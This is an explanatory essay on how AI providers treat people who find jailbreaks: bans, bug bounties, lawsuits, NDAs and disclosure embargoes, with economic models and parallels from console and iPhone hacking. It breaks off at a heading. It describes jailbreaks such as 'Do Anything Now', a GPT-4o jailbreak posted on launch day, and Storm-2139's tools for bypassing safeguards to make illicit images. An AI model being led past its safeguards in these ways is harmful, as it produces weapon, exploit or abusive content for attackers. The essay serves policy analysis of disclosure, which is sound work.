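# Banning or rewarding people identified as the source of AI jailbreaks

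## What can a provider do once it knows who found a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as working attack code or instructions for a weapon. Finding one in a commercial model usually requires an account with the provider, the company that runs the model and decides who may use it, so providers often learn which account a jailbreak came from. Since 2024, they have responded by suspending researchers, offering five-figure rewards, suing people who built tools to bypass safeguards, or sometimes only fixing the flaw.

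OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat reported that someone using the name Pliny the Prompter posted a working jailbreak on X at 2:29 that afternoon. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. Nobody had to search for the author, because the post was signed. OpenAI could treat the author as a customer who had broken its rules, or as a tester who had shown it a flaw on launch day for free. Neither closing the account nor giving a reward would have removed the prompt from X.

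### How much a jailbreak opens

A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak from the first months of ChatGPT that unlocked content about hacking and chemical and biological weapons, as well as prohibited sexual content. A narrow jailbreak depends on the particular question and gets the user little beyond the answer to it.

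Safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and stop the dangerous ones, now do most of the blocking. They sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

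The same post describes a jailbreak whose finders Anthropic knew. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Its own tests found that much weaker models could do the same things, and it classed the jailbreak as minor. The administration considered it more serious, and CNAS described the severity as contested while the model was still offline.

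Partly in answer to that dispute, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with its industry partners. It scores a cyber jailbreak on what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A published technique gets the full score for ease of access, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A jailbreak's severity therefore depends partly on what its discoverer does with it, even after the provider has a copy.

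### Finding, reporting, publishing and using

Calling someone "the person behind" a jailbreak conflates four acts that different people may have performed.

Finding a jailbreak usually breaks a provider's rules, even if the finder does nothing else with it. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, noted that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. OpenAI lists violations of its usage policies or terms of service as grounds for deactivating an account. A provider will therefore nearly always have grounds to ban the finder unless it authorised the testing beforehand, but whether a ban is a good idea depends mostly on other factors.

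Reporting means telling the provider. Software flaws are usually reported through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw privately and it is published after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center, which has brokered such arrangements for decades, treats disclosure as a series of decisions about how to act on the flaw and whom to inform, which ends once no action remains and everyone who needs to know has heard. The period when the parties keep the flaw from the public is called the embargo.

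A report can also go without a substantive response. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount that Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If he had then gone public, a provider looking only at the publication would have missed his attempt to report the jailbreak.

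Someone who finds a jailbreak can publicly announce that it exists, describe the general technique, or post the exact prompt. CNAS treats the last two as different levels of spread. Posting the prompt gives it to people who could never have found it themselves. Every other provider also learns about it, which wouldn't happen with a private report to one company.

An abuser is someone who uses or sells a jailbreak to cause harm or make money, whether or not they discovered it. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) gives the clearest picture of the trade. In the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, one group built tools for bypassing safeguards, a second modified them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and a third used them to make illicit images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Banning a member of the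 third group does not ban the person who wrote the tool.

### What identification establishes

Tracing gives the provider an account and a record of what that account did. These are useful, but they don't identify the person behind the account or their motive.

The person who found a jailbreak may have used somebody else's account. Storm-2139's members used the accounts of Microsoft's paying customers, logging in with credentials that those customers had accidentally exposed on public sites. In such a case, the account holder is a victim. People also share and lend accounts, so a provider can't be sure that the account holder is responsible even when nothing was stolen.

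The first account in the provider's records to use a jailbreak also doesn't necessarily belong to the person who discovered it. After the GPT-4o post on X, many accounts could have sent the same text within hours, and the one OpenAI noticed first might have belonged to a curious reader. Two people can also find the same jailbreak independently. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, warns that malicious actors may independently discover a flaw while its finder is keeping quiet about it.

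Motive is also hard to judge. Anthropic says that professionals carry out many of the hacking tasks it blocks as part of ordinary security work, and that only context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission, separates that work from an attack. A transcript contains little of that context.

In October 2026, OpenAI misread what a user's activity meant, though its record of that activity may have been accurate. The case, which involved reverse engineering and no jailbreak, was covered by the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). A security researcher who posts as @log4j had used OpenAI's services while taking apart the software of his own Samsung television. OpenAI deactivated his account for "Cyber Abuse", and he lost about $500 in credit with it. An OpenAI researcher known as roon said that such blocks were mostly accidents, because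 the line was hard to draw. Eleven days after the deactivation, the security researcher posted an email in which OpenAI apologised, wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored it.

The standard definition of good-faith research has the same difficulty. The US Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy defines it as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what one learns mainly to make systems safer. A provider's records can give some evidence of whether the person tried to avoid harm, but they don't record the person's purpose, and the provider has to decide before it can see how the findings are used. The department adds that calling something research is not a "free pass", and gives the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners. A provider that knows the account name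 still needs a way to test for motive.

### The possible responses

The least personal response is to fix the vulnerability without contacting anyone. Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Unlike action against a single discoverer, the fix applies to every user, including people nobody has identified. However, Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more of other customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A patch also covers only the provider's own models. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' systems, and a provider that fixes one quietly does not alert the other companies.

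CISA advises against silent fixes, in which a provider fixes a flaw without disclosing it. One traditional argument against them is that customers are slower to install an update when they have not heard of the flaw. This mostly does not apply to a hosted AI model, because the provider installs the fix itself. The other argument, that outsiders cannot judge how often safeguards fail if nobody tells them, applies fully to AI.

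A warning takes little effort and gives the person a chance to explain before the provider does anything drastic. It can also change the behaviour of someone who did not realise they had crossed a line. Providers have not always given one. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers had lost accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Their sample was informal and drawn from people who had chosen to do this research, so it does not show how often such suspensions happen.

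An account ban suspends or terminates a user's access. Once the provider has the jailbreak, a ban can still stop that account from misusing it before the provider patches it, and it makes the search for another jailbreak more expensive. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist after he showed that its image model reproduced copyrighted material. He lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and the company's blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it harder for him to come back. But a banned discoverer still knows the technique, can still publish or sell it, and has one less reason to stay on good terms with the company.

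A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under stated rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information on biological threats. Even when a provider already has the jailbreak, it can still pay the finder for a fuller explanation, for keeping the jailbreak quiet, for help in checking the fix, and for a first look at their next findings.

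A provider can keep the finder silent with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal stated information. Anthropic requires every participant in this programme to sign one, and it covers even jailbreaks that the company has since fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. Unlike an embargo, which typically ends after some months, an NDA of this kind has no end date, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that it protects the company's reputation more than the public. They accept that secrecy is justified before a patch, when a leaked jailbreak could do real harm. After the patch, I expect the case for secrecy to weaken quickly for the method but less for the dangerous output, which stays dangerous however well the classifier works.

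Legal action can disrupt an operation in ways that an account ban cannot. Microsoft sued ten unnamed members of Storm-2139 in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website on which the operation depended. When the filings became public, members began speculating about one another's identities, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Two months after suing, the company named four defendants and was preparing to refer people to the police. Microsoft calls the deterrent effect powerful, based on those emails and some forum discussion. The seizure is the firmer result, but it worked because there was a business to disrupt, and a hobbyist who has posted a prompt on X has no such infrastructure to seize.

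### Combining them, and promising not to

A provider can patch the jailbreak whatever else it does. A ban combines easily with a lawsuit, and a warning can come before either. Paying and banning the same person is harder but possible, since Anthropic has bounty participants open a separate account for authorised testing. A provider that patches before it confronts a discoverer has less to lose if the encounter goes badly, because nobody can recall a prompt once it is public. A ban is easier to undo, as when OpenAI restored a researcher's account after eleven days.

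A provider can also give up some of these options in advance, hoping that more people will report jailbreaks to it. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research under the provider's rules. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to ban or restrict their accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed the two together because a company that only promises not to sue researchers can still lock them out.

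Neither promise binds a prosecutor. The Justice Department's 2022 policy offers some reassurance, but an expert quoted by CyberScoop said it does not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne, which hosts many bounty programmes, now offers companies a separate safe harbor for AI research that expressly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. It also holds that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves.

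## How do bans and rewards change what a discoverer does next?

Once a provider has traced a jailbreak to an account, it has a copy and can start on a fix, so banning or rewarding the discoverer (the person who found or first published the jailbreak) has only a modest effect on that jailbreak. It matters more to people the provider has not identified, who may have jailbreaks of their own and who learn from the case how the provider might treat them.

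### What each option pays

Someone with a working jailbreak can report it to the provider, publish it under a name people know, publish it anonymously, sell it, or say nothing.

Reporting can bring a bounty and some credit, but the bounty is far from certain. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40% of submissions to software bounty programmes. Only the first report of a flaw earns a reward, so a person can spend weeks on one and get nothing. A report also gives the provider the person's name and an admission that they broke the rules.

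Publishing under a known name, including a pseudonym kept long enough to build a reputation, brings attention. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, explain that hackers want publicity because it raises their standing among other hackers and impresses employers, and that a few have built careers on it as consultants and media experts. Publishing anonymously brings less of this recognition, because the author may never be able to prove they wrote the work, but it also makes it harder for the provider to find anyone to ban.

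Discoverers may earn the most by selling what they find. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write in *Taking Stock* that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a software flaw than the software's maker will. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite a milder finding by Allodi that underground prices are comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties. The price depends largely on what a buyer can do with the flaw. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suggested to Sridhar and Ng that stolen social media logins fetch little on the black market, while stolen bank accounts are easy to turn into money. Consistent with this, finance companies in their data received about two fewer valid reports a month than others, where the median programme received four, although the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Jailbreak prices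 probably vary in the same way. Storm-2139 had customers for illicit celebrity images, but a prompt that makes a chatbot swear would probably attract few buyers.

A discoverer loses nothing by staying silent and can still choose any other option later. Silence is also common. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, in which nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability.

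A discoverer choosing among these options has to guess how likely each is to lead to a ban. Outsiders can't see how a provider makes such decisions, so they rely on its published rules and on what happened to other people. One well-publicised ban or payment can therefore change many people's decisions. What they learn from it depends on how much they can see. If a provider gives no reason for banning someone who reported a jailbreak, waited for a fix and then published, onlookers can't tell which of these acts led to the ban, so a cautious person will avoid all of them.

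### A worked example

A hypothetical discoverer has found a jailbreak that might win a $25,000 bounty. She puts the chance at 5%, since somebody may have reported it already or the provider may rule it out of scope, so the bounty's expected value is $1,250. She values private credit at $500, public fame at $3,000 and anonymous fame at $1,500. Losing her account would cost her $2,000.

She expects a 20% risk of a ban if she reports, 50% if she publishes by name and 10% if she publishes anonymously. Reporting is then worth $1,350 ($1,250 plus $500, minus 20% of $2,000), and anonymous publication is worth $1,300 ($1,500 minus 10% of $2,000). Named publication is worth the most, at $2,000 ($3,000 minus 50% of $2,000), so she publishes by name.

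| Provider's policy | Report | Publish by name | Publish anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban risks of 20%, 50% and 10% | $1,350 | **$2,000** | $1,300 |
| Ban everyone identified by name, reporters included | -$250 | $1,000 | **$1,300** |
| Exempt reporters, ban every named publisher | **$1,750** | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| The same, and let reporters publish after an embargo | **$3,650** | $1,000 | $1,300 |

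The blanket ban doesn't help the provider here. The prompt still becomes public, and the provider no longer knows whom to ask about it. For the discoverer, reporting is now worse than saying nothing, which brings no gain or loss.

Exempting reporters makes reporting pay more than publishing by name, but only if named publishers are also treated more strictly. If the risk for named publishers stayed at 50%, publishing by name would still pay $2,000, compared with $1,750 for reporting. Reporting pays more only if that risk exceeds 62.5%.

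Under the last policy, the discoverer may publish once the embargo ends. She keeps 80% of the fame, worth $2,400, instead of getting $500 of private credit, and the expected bounty brings her total to $3,650. The offer also works on people who care more about fame. Someone who valued it at $10,000 would get $9,250 by reporting and waiting, and $8,000 by publishing at once and taking the ban. Getting a similar effect with cash is expensive. At the original ban risks, the bounty would have to rise above $38,000 before reporting was worth more than named publication. Alternatively, the provider could keep the original $25,000 bounty and pay it more often, since a 7.6% chance of winning it would make the two options equal.

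The example leaves out buyers. An offer of $5,000 for the jailbreak would be worth more to the discoverer than any figure in the table, unless she feared prosecution or cared about the victims. Many discoverers do care, but the table doesn't include that. Someone with a spare account loses almost nothing from a ban, while a researcher whose work depends on access may lose far more than $2,000. Most people would take a certain $1,250 over a 5% chance of $25,000, though the two have the same expected value. The table also omits the harm a published jailbreak does to others. Because the discoverer already has the jailbreak at the start, the example doesn't show whether a bounty would lead more people to look for one.

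### Why a promise of leniency is hard to believe

Exempting reporters from bans works only if they trust the provider to honor the exemption. In the example, reporting pays $1,750 if the discoverer is certain the provider will do so. If she thinks there is more than a 22.5% chance that it will ban her anyway, publishing anonymously pays better.

She has some reason to doubt that the provider will keep its promise. Before she reports, the provider gains from promising leniency because it wants to know about the jailbreak. Once it knows, keeping the promise means paying the bounty and leaving an account open to someone who has shown she can get past the safeguards. After an embarrassing incident, officials or journalists may also ask why the company has done nothing about her. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which one side has good reason to make a promise but less reason to keep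 it once the other side has acted on it.

A provider's need for future reports is the main restraint on breaking its promises to reporters. Suppose it expects ten useful reports a year, each worth $20,000 to it, and would lose a fifth of them if it broke its word. It would give up $40,000 a year to save one $25,000 bounty. A provider that expects only one report a year would give up $4,000, and might well be tempted to break its word. The restraint works only if other discoverers hear about the broken promise. A reporter under an NDA may not be able to describe the jailbreak, which makes it harder to convince anyone that the ban was unfair.

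A provider can also technically keep its promise but pay less than the discoverer expected, since it usually decides what counts as new, severe or in scope. Oyama and colleagues recount a complaint from the security company GitGuardian that reviewers closed its reports of leaked private keys as "informative", a label that acknowledges a report but carries no payment. The reviewers wanted proof that GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack. They may have been following a rule written for other kinds of flaw.

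Permission to publish is a more reliable incentive than a promise not to ban, because the provider can't take back the fame that comes from publishing. Even if the discoverer in the example were certain she would be banned after reporting, she would still get $1,650 under the embargo policy, more than from publishing anonymously. This only works if the embargo has an end date that the provider can't keep pushing back.

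### What the economic models add

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines how long an embargo should last. In its model, a body acting in the public interest sets how long a software company has before a flaw becomes public, and the company decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the company typically patches later than would be best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm from the delay. A shorter period pushes it to act sooner. A discoverer who is allowed to publish on a known date puts similar pressure on an AI provider, and the provider removes that pressure if it bans people for publishing however long they waited. Customers of a hosted model have no patch to install, so the period can probably be shorter than for ordinary software, unless the jailbreak also works on other companies' models.

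Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, looked at what happens when somebody pays for flaws. They treat the search for a single flaw as a race between an honest finder and an attacker. The finder puts in effort α, the attacker puts in effort β, and each has a chance γ of finding the flaw without trying. The probability that the attacker gets there first is

(β + γ) × (1 − (α + γ)/2)

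A reward raises α, which directly lowers the attacker's chance of winning the race. It also lowers β, because an attacker who is more likely to lose has less reason to enter. In the paper's equations, using the values from one illustration where γ is zero and rewards are in arbitrary units, changing the reward from 0 to 10 cuts the attacker's chance of winning from about 7.3% to 5.9%. Roughly half of the drop comes from the finder arriving first, and the rest from the attacker trying less hard.

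Kannan and Telang were nonetheless wary of markets. They modelled a private company that buys flaws and sells protection to subscribers. Such a company has a reason to leak the flaws it bought, because attacks on non-subscribers lead more people to subscribe. In almost every case, users end up worse off than with no market. A publicly funded body that pays finders and informs everyone does best, unless volunteers already find enough flaws without pay, and Kannan and Telang suggest that public recognition might replace payment. An AI provider running its own bounty has no subscribers, so the finding about leaks doesn't apply directly. They also find that a buyer should offer less as people report more flaws without payment, which is more relevant to AI providers. But their model assumes that an honest finder always reports, so it doesn't cover someone who goes public after seeing another reporter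 banned.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) finds, in a model, that a higher bounty for severe flaws makes honest researchers succeed more often and attackers less often. The model assumes that the company commits to a bounty before anyone starts searching, so it leaves out the risk that the company will go back on its offer.

Oyama and colleagues extended that model to the rules that bounty platforms have introduced to limit floods of low-quality AI-written reports, such as deposits, identity checks and demands for a working demonstration. These rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never submit reports. In the main version of the model, raising the cost of taking part cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, but not enough to make up for the missing researchers. If reviewing reports costs the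 company nothing, its expected costs rise by about 9%. If reviewing is expensive, the company can save money overall because fewer reports arrive, though companies with the most to lose from an attack are the least likely to benefit.

The risk of losing an account for reporting a jailbreak falls on people who report, not on abusers, who don't. Bans for misuse can affect abusers because they need an account to use a hosted model, whereas an attacker can study a copy of some software at home.

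### How much a higher bounty buys

Sridhar and Ng estimated how strongly hackers respond to money, using HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020 that covered more than 50,000 valid reports. At the median, they put the price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a 10% higher bounty brings 1 to 2% more valid reports. They infer that hackers work largely for experience and reputation, or out of altruism. They acknowledge that the true elasticity is probably higher, because they could not account for how severe the flaws were.

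At Google, the response to higher rewards varied greatly with the severity of the flaw. In July 2024, the company raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's own records to compare the months before and after. The number of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical rose by 55% while the average reward for them more than tripled, an elasticity of 0.24, which is close to Sridhar and Ng's range. For flaws in products where a failure would have global impact, the elasticity was about 7, but the estimate is very uncertain (2 to 32) because such finds are rare. Two Google programmes that didn't change their rewards saw no significant change. Wang and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the higher rewards caused the increases, but their evidence is fairly good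 for the most valuable flaws.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and existing researchers shifted their attention to harder targets. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who respond to higher pay, from people who come across a flaw while using a product and report it for other reasons. Many jailbreak hobbyists probably resemble the second group, so a larger bounty may motivate them less than credit or permission to publish. Cash should work best for attracting the few people who can find a universal jailbreak in a well-defended model.

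### Do rewards create more jailbreaks?

One objection to bounties is that they pay people to find jailbreaks that might otherwise have gone undiscovered and done no harm. The Google results give this objection some support, since higher rewards brought in more of the most dangerous flaws. Most participants will also go unpaid. With the 5% chance of payment in the worked example, 19 of every 20 reporters receive no bounty but know a technique that may still work. Even paying someone who found a jailbreak unprompted could encourage others to start looking.

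The security engineer Eric Rescorla raised the general form of this worry in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, which asks whether looking for software flaws is worthwhile at all. The usual reply is that somebody else will find the flaw anyway. The strength of that reply depends on how likely an abuser was to find the jailbreak independently while it still worked, and how likely a paid finder's copy is to leak or be sold before the patch. If the harm is the same in both cases, paying for the discovery makes people safer when independent discovery is more likely than a leak or sale.

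Estimates of how often different people independently find the same flaw in ordinary software vary widely. Ozment (2005) estimated just under 8% by counting Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder. Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for its Android phone software. For those two products, over 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

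The research institute RAND studied a private stockpile of secret flaws and found much less overlap. CyberScoop reported RAND's figures as 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On the 90-day figure, paying for a flaw that nobody had yet found would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 115 leaked. But Hanno Böck, who writes about security, objected that nobody could calculate such a rate without knowing what every other group had found in secret. Herr and colleagues' count has a similar gap, because attackers don't report the flaws they find. It also draws on products that many people search at once, partly because of bounties, which raises the rate.

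AI tools have since made simultaneous discovery more common, at least in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said they had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the reports are now correct, and every day two people report the same flaw, which Tarreau said "never happened before". *Security bugs*, a page in the kernel's documentation, now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day.

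Some Linux developers doubt that secrecy about flaws should end. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a flaw that two parties found and that became public early. Afterward, the developer Greg Dahlman argued that AI had made flaws much easier to find but not correspondingly quicker to fix. Shortening or dropping embargoes would not close that gap.

For jailbreaks, the reply is probably strong when many people run similar tools against the same public model. It is weaker for a universal jailbreak that takes an expert months to find, which is also the kind a provider would pay most for. For those jailbreaks, the provider has to keep the risk of a leak low by patching quickly and giving unpaid reporters a reason to stay on good terms. A provider can also measure rediscovery better than a software company can, because it can search its stored traffic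 for a reported technique and count how many other accounts had already used it.

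## What happened when software and console makers punished or paid hackers?

Software and console makers have tried both bans and bounties on hackers. Game consoles are probably the closest parallel to AI models. Console hackers also use the word "jailbreak", for a modification that lets the machine run software its maker has not approved. The same modification lets an owner run home-made programs or pirated games, so the maker can't tell a hobbyist from a pirate by the technique alone.

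### Sony sues George Hotz

George Hotz, an American hacker already known for unlocking the iPhone, posted material online that let people bypass the PlayStation 3's security. Sony's American games division sued him on 11 January 2011. The U.S. District Court's *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011) lists claims including breach of contract, trespass, computer fraud and violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against bypassing copy protection. Hotz denied them all. Sony also sued several alleged members of fail0verflow, a group Sony said had laid the groundwork for his jailbreak.

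The court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 January and a preliminary injunction on 28 February, and Hotz had to take down his posts. *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit* (Graft, 2011) reports that the court also let Sony impound his hard drives and demand records from PayPal, Twitter, YouTube and Google. JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz* reports that one of Sony's subpoenas covered the IP addresses of visitors to his site. Hotz lived in New Jersey and argued that a California court had no power over him. The court never ruled on that because the two sides settled on 31 March. They announced the settlement on 11 April.

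Under the settlement, Hotz may never bypass the security of any Sony product, whatever his purpose. He may not distribute tools for doing so, or knowingly link to sites that offer them. He owes $10,000 for each violation, and each download of a forbidden tool counts separately, with the total for downloads capped at $250,000. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that these terms also forbid lawful research and discussion. Sony dropped its claims against the alleged fail0verflow members and dozens of unnamed defendants. The other terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether either side paid the other.

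The judgment restrained Hotz, but other sites had already copied what he posted, and PC World argued at the time that this would limit the judgment's effect. The lawsuit also made Sony a target. In a letter to Congress, which GamesIndustry.biz published as *Kaz Hirai's letter to Congress on the PSN breach*, games division head Kazuo Hirai wrote that the hacker collective Anonymous had flooded several Sony companies' servers with traffic to protest the suit. He also wrote that Sony's staff noticed an intrusion into the PlayStation Network, its online gaming service, on 19 April, eight days after the settlement announcement, and shut the service down the next day. Kotaku reported that Sony had 77 million accounts on the affected services, about 12.3 million of them with credit card details on file.

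It is much less clear that the lawsuit led to the intrusion. Intruders left a file named "Anonymous" on a server at another Sony company, but anyone could have planted it. Hirai wrote that Sony might never know whether the protesters had conspired with the thieves or unwittingly given them cover. He also said that defending against the protest may have made the theft harder to spot. That explanation suited Sony, because it made the company's slow detection look less like negligence. Sony and Hotz said in a joint statement, PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), that Hotz had no part in the attacks, but he responded to the settlement by calling for a boycott of Sony products.

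Sony's lawsuit silenced one hacker who had found a flaw, but only after his work had spread, and it provoked people who had never found a flaw in a PlayStation. Nobody can count how many other hackers the case deterred from hacking Sony's consoles.

### Sony starts paying

Sony started an invitation-only bug bounty in 2019 (Cimpanu, *Sony launches PlayStation bug bounty program with rewards of $50K+*) and opened it to everyone on 24 June 2020. McAloon (2020) put the advertised rewards at $100 to $50,000, but PlayStation Blog's *Announcing the PlayStation Bug Bounty Program* gave $50,000 as the minimum for critical flaws in the PlayStation 4.

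The best-known participant is Andy Nguyen, a security engineer who publishes as TheFloW. In 2018, he released a jailbreak for Sony's handheld console, the Vita, while it still worked on the newest system software. He found a later flaw, in the PlayStation 4, on 9 June 2019, reported it to Sony in March 2020, and waited to publish it until 6 July 2020, more than two months after Sony had patched it. Most of these dates come from Security Report's *PlayStation discloses “severe” Use-After-Free kernel vulnerability*. Sony paid him $10,000, and the console-hacking site Wololo reported in *PS4* (2020) that he thanked the company for allowing full disclosure.

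Nguyen did the same with the PlayStation 5. According to Wololo's *TheFloW discloses potential PS5 Kernel Exploit* (2025), he reported a flaw in December 2024, Sony probably patched it in January 2025, and his report became public in April. PlayStation and the hacker decide together whether to disclose the details.

Other people also published flaws only after Sony knew about them. In May 2022, a researcher called m00nbsd published a flaw affecting both consoles, which Sony had fixed in late 2021 (Wololo, *PS5*, 2022). *This Is For The Pwners* (Meffre, 2020) presented a flaw in the PlayStation 4's web browser that Meffre's team had first reported to Sony's bug bounty program.

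A writer at Notebookcheck had nearly given up hope of another PlayStation 4 jailbreak, assuming that the bounty would stop hackers from publishing what they reported. Nguyen's release came about a week later. It needed a second flaw, in the console's browser, to work as a full jailbreak, and public exploits for such flaws existed only for somewhat older versions of the system software. The writer therefore told people who wanted a jailbreak not to update beyond those versions.

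Public jailbreaks continued under Sony's bounty program, but the bounty delayed some of them until after Sony had patched the flaw. The patch protected owners who installed it, while hobbyists with older software could still jailbreak their consoles. This is probably better for Sony than a jailbreak that works on every console the day it is released.

The bounty may not be the only reason hackers reported flaws privately. Nguyen made his 2020 report three months before the public programme opened, so the public offer can't have prompted it, although the private one might have. He had also waited nine months before telling Sony, and the private programme was running for at least part of that time. Hobbyist hackers often become security professionals, who normally report flaws privately and whose careers benefit from published credit. Consoles also became harder to break into, so only a few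 experts could still do it. Researchers who sold a flaw or kept it for themselves don't appear in the record.

Money alone is unlikely to explain why hackers reported flaws to Sony. PortSwigger reported in July 2020 that Sony had paid out $177,500, with an average bounty of $400. Nguyen's $10,000 was far above that average, but still modest for work that only a handful of people could do. Larger payments came later, including $50,000 to Aapo Oksman for a critical console flaw, according to De Meo in *A PlayStation Console Critical Vulnerability Was Recently Fixed*. For people like Nguyen, permission to publish was probably worth at least as much as the cash, and Sony could offer it because the patch came first.

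### Nintendo and the sellers

Nintendo started its bounty in 2016, four years before Sony's public programme, and offered up to $20,000. In 2020, US prosecutors charged three alleged members of Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices and software for playing pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. One was Gary Bowser, a Canadian who had run websites for the group and promoted its products. He pleaded guilty in 2021, agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution, and received a 40-month prison sentence in February 2022. In a separate civil case, he agreed to pay Nintendo another $10 million.

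Hotz published his own work for free and said he never meant to help pirates, whereas Bowser helped sell other people's work. Nintendo could support Bowser's prosecution without threatening people who reported flaws to its bounty program. The prosecution also took a seller out of the market, though cheap copies of the group's device later went on sale under other names.

The bounty's effect is hard to judge because the flaw that let people hack the early Switch was in a chip made by Nvidia, in memory that no update could change. The researcher Kate Temkin reported it to Nvidia before publishing it in April 2018. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet built, so hobbyists and pirates could still hack every Switch already sold. A bigger bounty would have given Nintendo earlier warning, but not a way to remove the flaw from those consoles. Piracy on the Switch is therefore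 little evidence of whether either the rewards or the prosecutions worked.

### Apple and the price of an iPhone jailbreak

Apple began paying invited researchers in 2016, with a top reward of $200,000. At the end of 2019, it opened the programme to everyone and raised the maximum to $1 million, which it has since increased. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, counts Apple's rewards among the highest in the industry and credits the company with improving the reporting process.

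Private buyers were already paying more. Zerodium, a broker that bought working attacks and sold them mainly to governments, offered $1 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak in 2015 and $2 million in 2019. During those years, free public jailbreaks for new iPhones became rarer. Someone who would once have posted a jailbreak for fame could now earn a lot of money by keeping it from the public and reporting or selling it instead.

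Apple's own engineering could explain the decline just as well. Each generation of iPhone added defences, so a jailbreak took more work and had to exploit more separate flaws. Demand also fell because Apple gradually built in features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. Fear of the law probably mattered less, because US copyright regulators had allowed owners to jailbreak their own phones since 2010.

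Two episodes suggest that payment did not decide everything. In September 2019, the hacker axi0mX gave away checkm8, an attack on several generations of iPhone that Apple could not fix on phones already sold. In May 2020, Zerodium said it would stop buying some kinds of iPhone attack for a few months because it had received too many. If so many were for sale, hackers were still finding them, and the shortage of public jailbreaks was a poor measure of how many flaws people knew about. An AI provider that sees fewer jailbreaks on social media after raising its bounty could likewise wrongly conclude that people know of fewer.

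### Microsoft's dispute with Nightmare Eclipse

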